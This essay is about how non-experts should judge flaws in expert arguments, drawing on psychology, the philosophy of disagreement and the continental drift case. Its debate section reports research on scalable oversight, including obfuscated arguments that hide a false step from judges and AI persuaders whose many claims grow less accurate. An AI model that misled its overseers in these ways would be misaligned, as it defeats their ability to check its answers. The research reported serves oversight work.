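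In a separate task, participants labeled the parts of an argument. Students correctly identified the statement that connects the evidence to the claim only 25% of the time. The surgeon's assumption that the torn cartilage causes the knee pain is one such statement, and people often leave these statements out of ordinary arguments. Untrained readers may therefore be worst at seeing the part of an argument where a fatal flaw is most often hidden.

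The study was small and covered only one topic, which was in the scientists' own field. It can't show that scientific training caused their advantage, because people who reason carefully may be more likely to become scientists. The researchers also chose blunt fallacies because nobody needs formal training to notice them. Flaws that survive a long dispute between experts are probably harder to find.

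Practice seems to help. In an earlier experiment that von der Mühlen and colleagues describe, high school and college students became better at evaluating short arguments after a tutorial that explained how arguments work and gave them immediate feedback. An observer of a real dispute rarely gets such feedback, because nobody can tell him afterward which arguments were weak.

### Easy reading and misplaced confidence

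Readers who can't judge an argument may still avoid a mistake if they know they can't and ask someone better informed. Several experiments suggest that simple writing makes them less likely to ask.

In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues gave laypeople short texts arguing for claims about medical causes. Some versions used many technical terms, and others replaced them with familiar words. People who read the easy versions agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult an expert, even though the medical question was just as complicated in both versions.

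*When science becomes too easy* (2017) extended this to real journalism. As Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, 73 Germans read articles about four health claims that an imaginary friend wanted to check, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Two of the articles came from publications for specialists and two from the popular press. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claim and were less inclined to say they needed an expert, although they didn't feel completely sure. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* left open whether the effect was robust and whether readers would feel as confident about the chemistry of photosynthesis as about coffee and strokes.

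The effect may depend on what the reader already believes. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested 43 students who were convinced that humans cause climate change. Each student read an easy and a difficult text attributing it to human activity, and an easy and a difficult text attributing it to natural causes. When the texts matched their view, students trusted their own judgement more after the easy text than after the difficult one (an average of 4.6 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale) and had less desire to consult an expert (3.9 against 4.9). When the texts opposed their view, easiness made no reliable difference to either measure. Since all the students were on the same side of one question, the experiment can't show whether people who deny human-caused climate change behave in the same way.

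Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students animated videos about psychological studies. Simplified videos made the studies seem more credible and made students more confident that they could evaluate them, though the second effect was small. Simplification did not make students significantly more willing to make a decision without further information. Some students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the bias that simplification can cause and how to resist it, but this made no difference.

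These experiments measured readers' confidence, not whether their verdicts got worse. A patient who understands his surgeon's argument can check more of it than one who doesn't, so some of his extra confidence is justified. But he would be wrong to assume that an argument he can follow is complete. Critics often first encounter an expert's argument in a newspaper column or interview, where an editor has removed the details that make it hard to read. An observer who finds a gap there should look for the missing step in the expert's technical work before calling the gap a flaw.

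### Finding more fault with unwelcome evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, ran the best-known experiment on uneven scrutiny. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment, all with strong views. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. The students read criticisms of both studies and then rated how well each had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

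Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. The average ratings in the two experiments were:

| Result of the invented study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| It does not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, each group gave a higher rating to the study that supported its view. In the 1979 experiment, each method was paired with one finding for some participants and the opposite finding for others, so a difference in quality between the methods can't explain the ratings.

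Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence pushes opposing groups further apart. By the end of their experiment, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further towards it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. This conclusion has held up less well. Guess and Coppock point out that everyone in the original experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no control group. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. They also report that the two groups did not move apart in any replication that measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed.

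So people can judge a piece of evidence harshly and still learn from it. For an observer who thinks he has found a flaw, the quality rating matters more than the learning, because he is about to dismiss a side based on a judgment like "this study is badly done."

Some extra suspicion of unwelcome results is reasonable. Suppose a reader has good grounds to be 90% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder. He thinks that 30% of studies on the subject are unsound and no better than a coin toss, and that the rest get the right answer 90% of the time. He should then put the chance that a study is unsound at about 54% if it finds that the death penalty deters murder, and at about 21% if it finds no deterrent effect. But his extra suspicion is only as well founded as his original 90%. Someone who got that figure from his friends would be just as suspicious, without good reason. Neither reader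 can treat his suspicion as new evidence for his belief, since the suspicion came from that belief.

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced science students in a laboratory and then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about parapsychology. The scientists, like the students, rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs. In the laboratory, the effect grew with the strength of the belief. It was larger for general judgments, such as overall quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. An observer who thinks an argument is bad can guard against this bias by writing down exactly which step fails, because a vague sense of poor quality is more likely than a specific objection to come from dislike of the conclusion.

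Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects similar results from other professions. Software testers, experienced or not, tend to choose tests that would confirm that a program works. The order in which professional philosophers read moral problems affects their answers, even when they know the problems well. Mizrahi concludes that, without some other justification, an expert's opinion should not count as evidence at all. This conclusion is too strong, because two people can share a bias and still differ greatly in accuracy. An experienced knee surgeon may favour evidence for her own operation as much as a student does and still be right about knees far more often. But bias does matter when experts judge a rival's argument, so an expert's claim that an opponent has made a fatal mistake is weaker evidence if the expert already disagreed with that opponent.

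People can apply standards unevenly even without a long-held belief to defend. Von der Mühlen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told participants which claim to defend in a debate. The participants applied the proper tests to arguments against their claim but neglected them for arguments in its favour.

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the capital punishment experiment with extra instructions and found a partial remedy for the bias. Telling people to be fair and unbiased had little effect, but telling them to ask whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result largely removed the bias. A patient who thinks a surgeon's small study proves nothing can ask himself whether he would also reject a study of that size if it favoured exercise.

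### Hearing both sides argued

In the experiments so far, people mostly read arguments alone. AI researchers have studied what happens when two better-informed debaters argue for opposite answers, because they hope debate will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about long stories they had not read. Two experienced human debaters, who had read the story, argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. When they questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, they were right 74% of the time.

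Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 88% after a debate, and somewhere in between after hearing from a single adviser. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Michael and colleagues found signs of the same effect in debates, but when judges heard from only one adviser, a more skilful adviser made them less accurate.

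These judges had an advantage that the patient lacks, because the answer was in the story, the quotations were genuine, and a debater could expose a misleading quotation by showing the next sentence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks with AI models as judges. The judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Results were mixed on mathematics and other problems where the judge had all the information and lacked only ability. Outsiders in a dispute about superintelligence usually lack both, and no text contains the answer.

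In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested people who already had opinions, which makes the experiment closer to a real dispute. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change with help from either one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Those who heard both sides were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate. People who started with mainstream views gained the most, and sceptics gained less.

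### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate works best when the honest debater can point to the step where her opponent goes wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that she sometimes couldn't in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false answer out of many steps that each looked plausible. The honest debater knew that the answer was false, so at least one step had to be wrong, but she couldn't tell which, and the dishonest debater didn't have to know either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

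Suppose an inventor presents plans for a machine that runs forever without fuel, supported by a 100-step calculation. A physicist is sure that the machine won't work because it would violate the conservation of energy, but she has no idea which step is wrong. If there is only one wrong step and she has to pick a step for a judge to examine, she has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one. She will probably attack a correct step and lose. She could say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct calculation, so the judge couldn't tell from that claim alone whether she was right.

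If an observer choosing between experts searches an argument carefully and finds no flaw, he has learned less than he may think, especially if the argument is long. He can also reasonably reject an argument without finding its flaw, but only if he has strong independent evidence against its conclusion. The physicist can reject the machine this way because of the conservation of energy. Nothing comparable exists for superintelligence, so neither side can reasonably dismiss the other's argument by saying that it must be wrong somewhere.

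In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their protocol no longer requires the critic to find the bad step:

1. One debater, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller claims that are supposed to support it.
2. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim.
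3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one simple enough for a human judge to check.

In the example of the machine, the physicist can express doubt about the whole argument without pretending to know where the error is. As estimator, she can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If errors are independent, the probability that every step holds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the inventor has not established his conclusion. To win, he has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which he can't do reliably if he knows no better than she does which steps are true.

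The guarantee depends on an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability, which is roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't make a large difference to the probability of the main claim. The inventor's calculation fails this condition, because raising each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise the whole from 37% to about 90%. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that doesn't depend on a long series of nearly certain steps, and some true claims may have no such argument. The proposal is also a mathematical result about ideal debaters, so it doesn't show that human judges would do better with it.

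An observer who distrusts a long argument but can't find the flaw can still estimate a probability for each essential step and work out how likely it is that all of them hold. This usually gives him a reason to discount the argument, but not to dismiss it.

### Being convinced by a good persuader

Research on AI systems suggests that people cannot reliably tell good arguments from bad ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on conversations about political issues between 19 AI models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Few people can check a dozen facts during a conversation, so a large number of claims can have the effect of strong evidence even when several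 are false.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study compared persuasiveness rather than accuracy, and a donation doesn't show that anyone accepted a false claim. But if an AI system or an expert can convince people of almost anything, the fact that people were convinced is little evidence that a claim is true.

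The same applies to feeling convinced that an argument is flawed, since a skilful critic can produce that feeling. Before acting on it, the observer should read a reply from an equally capable defender, because in the debate experiments a skilful adviser helped the judges more when an opponent could answer him.

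## Judging the other side without assuming it is wrong

Suppose a patient is convinced that he needs knee surgery, and a doctor argues for exercise instead. He can't say which step of her argument is wrong, but he is sure that he needs surgery, so he decides that her argument must contain a mistake. He then decides that a doctor who makes such mistakes deserves no weight. This is circular, because the question was whether he needs surgery, and he has used his own answer to disqualify someone who gave a different one. A patient convinced that he needs exercise instead could dismiss a surgeon in the same way.

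The circular reasoning is harder to notice when the patient points to a definite fault in a study, such as its small size, but would have overlooked that fault if the study had favoured surgery.

Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion is not always circular. The physicist who rejected the perpetual motion machine had evidence for the conservation of energy that didn't depend on the inventor's calculation. An observer needs a way to distinguish the physicist's reasoning from the patient's.

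### Two friends and a restaurant bill

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* proposes a rule called Independence. Suppose someone believes a claim P and meets a person who disagrees. To decide whether and how far to change his mind, he has to evaluate how good her judgement about P is likely to be. Independence requires him to do this "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief", so he has to set aside his reasoning about P as well as his belief that P is true.

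Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends, here called Dan and Rosa, agree to add a 20% tip, split the total equally and round each share up to the nearest dollar. Both do the sum in their heads, and Dan gets $43 while Rosa gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, they checked with a calculator and found that they were right equally often. Neither is tired or drunk.

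If the bill is $71.20, Dan is right. Half of it is $35.60, the tip adds $7.12, and the total of $42.72 rounds up to $43. But if he dismissed Rosa's answer because of this calculation, he would be relying on the calculation that her answer gives him a reason to doubt. Without it, he has only their equally good records to go on, so he should think $45 is about as likely as $43. Philosophers call this conciliation, and they call a view "steadfast" if it generally lets people keep their confidence when others disagree.

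Independence alone doesn't lead to conciliation, because it covers only how Dan evaluates Rosa, not what he does with the result. Christensen adds that Dan should move towards Rosa's answer to the extent that he has good independent reason to think she is as well informed as he is and as likely to have reasoned correctly.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends a similar position, which Elga calls the equal weight view. On this view, Dan should ask what chance he would have given himself of being right if, before doing the sum, he had known only that he and Rosa would disagree in these circumstances. If the answer is 50%, he should now be 50% confident that he is right.

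Elga's argument for this uses the example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and consider themselves equally good at it. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right. After 100 disagreements, he would credit himself with about 70 correct calls and his friend with about 30, and conclude that he was the better judge without checking any results. Elga considers it absurd to reach that conclusion this way, even if the man really is the better judge.

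The circumstances of a disagreement can justify favouring one side. If Dan works out his share of a modest dinner as $28 and Rosa says $280, he can reasonably think that she made the mistake. Elga points out that Dan could have predicted, before they disagreed, that if one of them found the other's answer absurd, that answer would probably be wrong. But if Rosa finds his answer equally absurd, and each of them has been wrong in about half of such cases, they are equally likely to be right.

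Christensen adds a case in which Dan works out his share on paper, repeats the sum on a reliable calculator and gets $43 every time. Rosa seems to have been just as careful and still says $45. Two careful people would almost never disagree about such an easy sum, so one of them is probably joking, lying or badly confused. Dan can be fairly sure he isn't, but less sure about Rosa. He can therefore stay confident in $43 without breaking Independence, because he could have planned this reasoning before he saw the bill.

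### Finding a flaw without breaking the rule

Independence may seem to stop an observer from ever dismissing an expert over a flawed argument. The observer finds the flaw by reasoning about the disputed question, and if the expert denies that it is a flaw, that reasoning is in dispute too.

Christensen suggests a solution, which he calls very rough, in which people may need to set aside only the steps that the other side disputes. If Rosa agrees that each share is $42.72 before rounding but still says $45, Dan can use the $42.72 as evidence against her answer. In the same way, an observer can build an objection from premises that the experts he is criticising accept.

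Some of the best criticisms of famous arguments don't assume that the conclusion is wrong. Lucas's argument required him to know that his own mind was consistent, and his critics could use Gödel's second theorem, which he accepted, to explain why this was a problem. Perry criticized Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age using Kelvin's own measurements, without assuming that the Earth was older. A critic who had said that Kelvin must be wrong because the Earth is billions of years old would have been right about the age but would have given Kelvin no reason to change his mind.

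### The case for sticking to correct reasoning

Many philosophers find it strange that Dan should become so unsure of a sum that he did correctly. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly argues against equal weight with an example of two people who have the same evidence about a hypothesis. The evidence counts against the hypothesis, and the reasonable credence is 0.2. One person judges the evidence correctly and has that credence, while the other badly overestimates the evidence in favour and has a credence of 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5.

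Kelly agrees that the person at 0.8 should become less confident, and he finds it plausible that the person at 0.2 should move up somewhat. But he doesn't believe they should move equally far when one had responded well to the evidence and the other had not. After they meet, they know each other's opinions, but they also still have the original evidence. If they split the difference, they will arrive at 0.5 whether that evidence was strong, weak or worthless. Splitting the difference would make sense for someone who had heard only their two opinions, or for the two of them if they had forgotten the evidence, but not while they can still examine it.

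Kelly also imagines two people who unreasonably start with credences of 0.7 and 0.9 when their evidence supports only 0.3. They compare notes and settle on 0.8. It would be odd if this made 0.8 a reasonable credence, since neither had anything to offer the other except the same misjudged evidence. Kelly compares disagreement between people to a conflict between one person's own beliefs. Someone who notices that two of his beliefs contradict each other doesn't have to give up both, and can often keep the one with better support.

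According to what Elga calls the "right-reasons view", a person may stick to his belief after a disagreement if he evaluated the evidence correctly. In the view's most extreme form, he needn't change his belief at all. In *Online Papers*, a page of summaries of his work, Kelly also says there is good reason to reject Independence.

Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement of an equally good judge. It doesn't repair an earlier mistake, so he can agree with Kelly that the pair at 0.8 are still unreasonable. To explain why even a correct reasoner should move toward the other person's view, he imagines taking part in a drug trial. He has a 50% chance of receiving a pill that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing, and he has watched recordings of himself heatedly defending wrong answers after taking it. He should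 then be much less confident than usual in his next answer, even if he received the placebo and his algebra is perfect. A capable friend's disagreement is likewise evidence that a person may have made a mistake.

He also argues that everyone has to set aside some of their own reasoning. Given the bill and the tip, $43 is certainly correct. If Dan relied fully on his arithmetic, he would have to stay certain of $43 even if a hundred skilled friends all told him he was wrong. Nobody with a moderate view accepts that, so Dan has to treat his calculation as possibly mistaken.

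A defender of the right-reasons view could say that a standard can be correct even if people can't always tell whether they have met it. A doctor ought to prescribe the drug that works, even though a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug also believes it works. This is a good reply if the question is what makes a belief reasonable, but it is less useful to an observer deciding whether to dismiss an expert, because the observer's own reasoning will probably seem right to him whether or not it is.

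Kelly and Christensen disagree less when the observer is a third person. Suppose the observer has studied the evidence in Kelly's first case, is about as good at judging it as the other two, and also arrives at 0.2. He then learns that one of them agrees with him and the other says 0.8. Christensen accepts that the observer should end up below 0.5, because the agreement partly offsets the dissent. So an observer who is competent to judge the evidence can let his own assessment favour one side and still give the other some weight. Christensen notes that this wouldn't apply if the other two knew so much more than the observer that he shouldn't try to judge the evidence himself.

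### The man in the foil hat

Another objection to Independence concerns people who dispute nearly everything. Christensen imagines meeting a man in an aluminium foil hat who says that most people are deluded, and that Elvis appeared in his breakfast waffle and told him only people with foil hats can think straight. Anyone who sets aside everything the man disputes has to set aside even the belief that they themselves are sane. They then have no reason left to think they are more reliable than the man, but they obviously shouldn't start to doubt their whole picture of the world.

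Christensen's answer depends on what the passer-by should do when he has no independent evidence either way. Under one possible rule, he must move towards the other person's view unless he has good independent reason to think himself more reliable. This rule would force him to take the man in the hat seriously. Christensen prefers a rule under which the passer-by must move only to the extent that he has good independent reason to think the other person equally reliable. Dan has plenty of such evidence about Rosa, but the passer-by has almost none about the man in the hat.

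This rule solves the problem for the passer-by, but the man in the hat can use it to ignore everyone else. Anyone could avoid conciliating by disputing more and more of what his critics believe. The rule also lets the passer-by keep his own beliefs without showing that the man's arguments are flawed.

Elga discusses a more realistic case, in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and much of the rest of ethics. He thinks that if Ann sets all of this aside, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she considers Beth, so the equal weight view gives no definite verdict. Christensen isn't sure this is right, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Elga thinks most disagreements about controversial issues are like Ann and Beth's. In the rarer cases where two people share much of their outlook and differ only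 on a few linked questions, they may well consider each other about equally reliable, and each should then give the other's view significant weight.

The dispute over superintelligence seems to be one of these rarer cases. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun worked on the same methods and can examine the same AI systems. This gives them a lot of common ground for judging one another, so none of them can treat the others like the man in the hat.

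A long series of disagreements can sometimes show that one person is generally unreliable. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. A reader knows his almanac comes from a good publisher. If it disagrees with a stranger's almanac about one yes-or-no question, and errors are independent, the reader's almanac has a 60% chance of being right. If the two almanacs also disagree about a second, unrelated question, the chance that the reader's was right about the first rises to 93%, because the stranger's almanac is probably one of the unreliable 1%.

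The reader needs an independent reason to trust his own almanac, and the questions have to be unrelated. Experts on superintelligence have many disagreements, but these are linked. An expert who expects slow progress will probably also expect people to have time to correct mistakes and doubt that an AI system could suddenly take control. All three disagreements with a more worried colleague might come from one difference about the speed of progress, so they are poor evidence that either expert is generally unreliable.

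### Why modest observers distrust the flaws they find

Dan knows as much about restaurant bills as Rosa does, but most people who follow a dispute between experts know less than the experts. Gregory Lewis defends a cautious approach in the essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. If an observer thinks he sees a flaw in an argument, but qualified people don't accept that it is one, he is more likely to be mistaken than they are.

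A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that he has found a real flaw in the surgeon's argument. He asks a neutral specialist, who would recognise a real flaw 80% of the time and would wrongly accept an imaginary one 10% of the time. She tells him that it isn't a flaw. The chance that it is real falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18.$$

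If another specialist independently gives the same answer, it falls to about 5%. The patient may still not see what is wrong with his objection, but he shouldn't dismiss the surgeon because of it.

Some philosophers think that an observer should defer completely. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* describes Joseph Raz's argument for this. Suppose an authority is right more often than I am. If I make up my own mind first and then give its opinion some extra weight, I will still overrule it sometimes, and in those cases I will make mistakes at my own, higher rate. I would do better to let its judgement replace mine. Lackey also describes an experiment in which rats and people predict the colour of the next light, which is green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they can expect to be right in about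 62.5% of cases.

Lackey rejects complete deference to experts. Under complete deference, someone who regarded his pastor as a moral authority would have to believe the pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men, despite all his evidence to the contrary. Elga similarly argues that if a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain eggplants, listeners should conclude that something has gone wrong with the forecaster. Members of a closed group may also honestly judge that its leaders are the best guides to the truth, because the group taught them how to judge. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions people weigh alongside their other evidence.

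Deference is especially difficult where experts disagree, since people in such fields often also disagree about who the experts are. A modest observer of the superintelligence dispute can't simply adopt the expert opinion, because the experts don't share one. If informed and neutral people deny that he has found a flaw in one side's argument, modesty is a reason not to dismiss that side. But it isn't a reason to believe either side over the other, so he is left giving weight to both.

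### When deference fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* that such deference can be self-defeating, and that some institutions err in predictable ways.

The advice to defer can count against itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view. Anyone who holds it should therefore become less confident in it on learning that equally good philosophers reject it. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in conciliation than conciliation allows. This is awkward, but it doesn't show that the view is false, since people can have good reason to doubt a true theory when many capable colleagues reject it.

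Deference can also stop a field from correcting itself. If every specialist adopts the majority opinion, the majority grows without anyone checking the arguments, and a later observer may mistake the copying for independent agreement. Perry would not have helped science by keeping quiet because Kelvin was the greater physicist. But he could have published his objection and still thought that Kelvin was probably right. An observer can likewise tell people the credence he reaches from his own reading of the arguments, and bet using another that allows for what others think.

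The argument about institutions is a stronger reason to depart from expert opinion. Suppose a hospital pays its surgeons for each operation, and the same surgeons write its guidelines for knee treatment. A patient can predict that they will recommend surgery too often without knowing anything about knees. If he thinks he has found a flaw in their reasoning and they reject his objection, their rejection is weaker evidence that he is wrong. If they would reject the objection 80% of the time when the flaw is real and 90% of the time when it is imaginary, their rejection lowers his estimate that the flaw is real only from 50% to about 47%, so he can largely ignore it.

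He can't treat the surgeons' rejection as evidence for his objection, though. Unless they are more likely to reject real flaws than imaginary ones, their rejection can't raise his estimate of the chance that the flaw is real above 50%. He would need another reason to believe that it is real, such as a test result or the opinion of surgeons at a hospital that pays them a fixed salary.

Stories about bad incentives are also easy to invent. Critics can say that AI companies play down the danger to avoid regulation, or that they exaggerate it to make their products seem powerful. Since such stories can explain either opinion, an observer should ask for evidence that the incentive changes people's conclusions. Goldman cites evidence of this sort from a comparison of cancer drug studies, in which company sponsors got far fewer unfavourable results than nonprofit sponsors.

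### Four questions to ask before dismissing a side

These arguments don't give an exact rule, but they suggest some checks for an observer who thinks he has found a fatal flaw.

- Would he call it a flaw if the argument supported his own view? Someone who rejects a warning about AI because it projects a trend into the future should be equally suspicious of the claim that progress will stay gradual because it has been gradual so far. Asking this question also reduced uneven scrutiny in the capital punishment experiments.
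- Do neutral experts, or members of the side itself, accept that it is a flaw? If the side's own members accept it, the observer no longer relies on disputed reasoning when he uses it against them. Neutral experts are the next best judges, provided that they have considered the objection and didn't just copy their opinions from one another.
- Has he heard the reply? He should be able to state it in a form that the side's defenders would recognise, and then say which part of it fails.
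- Can he explain how capable people came to make this mistake, without merely citing their motives? If he can't, he should take more seriously the possibility that the mistake is his.

An observer can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. If a whole field shares a mistaken assumption, for example, neutral experts will wrongly confirm his verdict. A side's members may also refuse to admit even an obvious flaw, so he can't strictly require their agreement. He can instead ask whether they have given an answer that neutral experts take seriously.

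### Explaining an opponent's error

A good explanation of an error shows why that particular error is tempting. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Rosa says the ball costs 10 cents, and Dan says 5. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so Rosa is wrong. Dan can also explain her answer, because someone who overlooks the word "more" would subtract $1 from $1.10 and get 10 cents.

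Trick questions like this one cast doubt on Independence. Dan uses his own reasoning about the price to explain Rosa's mistake, yet it still seems reasonable for him to trust his answer over hers. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents other counterexamples to the rule and to a revised version of it, and defends a third version. But Dan may not need an exception to the rule. Rosa presumably accepts that 10 cents and $1.10 make $1.20, so he can show her the mistake using only sums they agree on.

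An explanation that cites only motives is much weaker. The patient might say that the surgeon recommends surgery because the hospital pays her for each operation. If he is right, her recommendation carries little weight, since she would probably have made it whether or not he needed surgery. But her pay has no bearing on whether the torn cartilage causes his pain. If she has given him her full argument, he has to look for the flaw in that argument.

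The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why he holds such a silly opinion. Both sides of the superintelligence dispute can do this easily. A sceptic can say that alarmed researchers enjoy feeling important or have read too much science fiction, and an alarmed researcher can say that sceptics want to protect their salaries and their life's work. Both are assuming the error they claim to explain. Some people on the other side may have exactly these motives even if that side turns out to be right.

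Once the observer has shown that a flaw exists, an account of bias helps answer the modest observer's question of why so many qualified people would deny a real flaw. If they had a strong reason to overlook it, their denial counts for less, and he can regain some of the confidence he lost in his objection when they denied the flaw. But he can't regain more than he lost, so their bias can't make up for an objection that was weak to begin with.

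Kelvin's case shows why finding the flaw in an argument should come before explaining why an expert believed it. The agreement between his two estimates helps explain why such a good physicist held on to a mistaken age for the Earth. But Perry had already found the unsupported assumption, and his objection would have been just as damaging if nobody had ever explained Kelvin's confidence.

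## The cost of dismissing a side too early, and of never dismissing one

An observer can find a real flaw in an argument, have neutral experts confirm it, and still be wrong to reject the conclusion. Many geologists made this mistake about continental drift. But an observer determined never to make it may keep giving weight to arguments that others have thoroughly refuted.

### Wegener and the moving continents

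In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America seem to fit together, and nearly identical fossils turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. Cottier, in *Continental Drift*, reports that Wegener compared the matching rock formations to a torn newspaper whose lines of print join again. An ancient ice age also left traces across almost half the Earth, even in hot deserts. When Wegener put the southern continents back together on a map, these traces clustered around the South Pole, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*.

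Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. He tentatively suggested centrifugal force from the Earth's rotation, and tides that the Sun and Moon raise in the Earth itself. Critics correctly replied that these forces were far too weak and that a continent could not plough through solid ocean floor without breaking up. Wegener knew that the forces were inadequate, and wrote in 1929 that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared". He also thought Greenland was moving away from Europe at about two metres a year, which was roughly a hundred times too fast.

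But the flaw was in Wegener's explanation of the movement. His evidence that the continents had moved came from fossils, rocks and glacial deposits, and it didn't depend on the centrifugal and tidal forces he proposed. Similarly, a patient can have good evidence that exercise relieved his knee pain even if his doctor is wrong about why. The missing force was still a fair reason for doubt, because continents can't move unless something can push them.

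Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a mechanism, which the theory of continental drift had lacked. He argued that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, and that these currents carry the continents along. In *Continental Drift*, her account of the controversy, Oreskes says that many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause. She therefore considers it false that they rejected drift for lack of a mechanism.

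Oreskes attributes the especially strong hostility to continental drift in America to commitments geologists there already held. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence, and thought Wegener had started from a theory and looked for support afterwards. They used the present to interpret the past, for instance by inferring ancient climates from fossil animals, and drift threatened this method. They had also made very accurate predictions from one model of how the crust floats, and drift seemed to contradict that model. This objection was more serious, but the predictions mainly confirmed that the crust floats, which a rival model also implied.

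In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia argue that scientists at the time already had enough evidence to accept drift. They consider ancient climates, fossils and matching rocks separately, and estimate that each kind of evidence had a probability of about 0.9 if the continents had drifted and 0.1 if they had not. Each kind therefore multiplies the odds of drift by nine. If the three are independent, a geologist who began with a credence of 1% should have reached about 88%, before counting the evidence against drift.

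These estimates are probably generous. Fossils are part of the evidence for ancient climates, so the three kinds of evidence overlap. Two American geologists had also proposed in 1933 that animals crossed the oceans on strips of land that later sank, although the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. If each kind of evidence multiplied the odds by three instead of nine, the geologist would have ended at about 21%, which is too low to accept drift but much too high to dismiss it.

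New evidence from magnetism settled the question. Some rocks preserve the direction the Earth's magnetic field had when they formed, and in the 1950s two British groups found that rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Comparisons between India and Australia suggested that the continents had moved, not just the poles. Geologists then proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Because the Earth's field reverses from time to time, the spreading floor should carry parallel stripes of rock with opposite magnetism. Oreskes reports that scientists had confirmed this by 1966. In 1967 and 1968 they combined the findings into plate tectonics, the theory that the continents ride on large plates that move a few centimetres a year.

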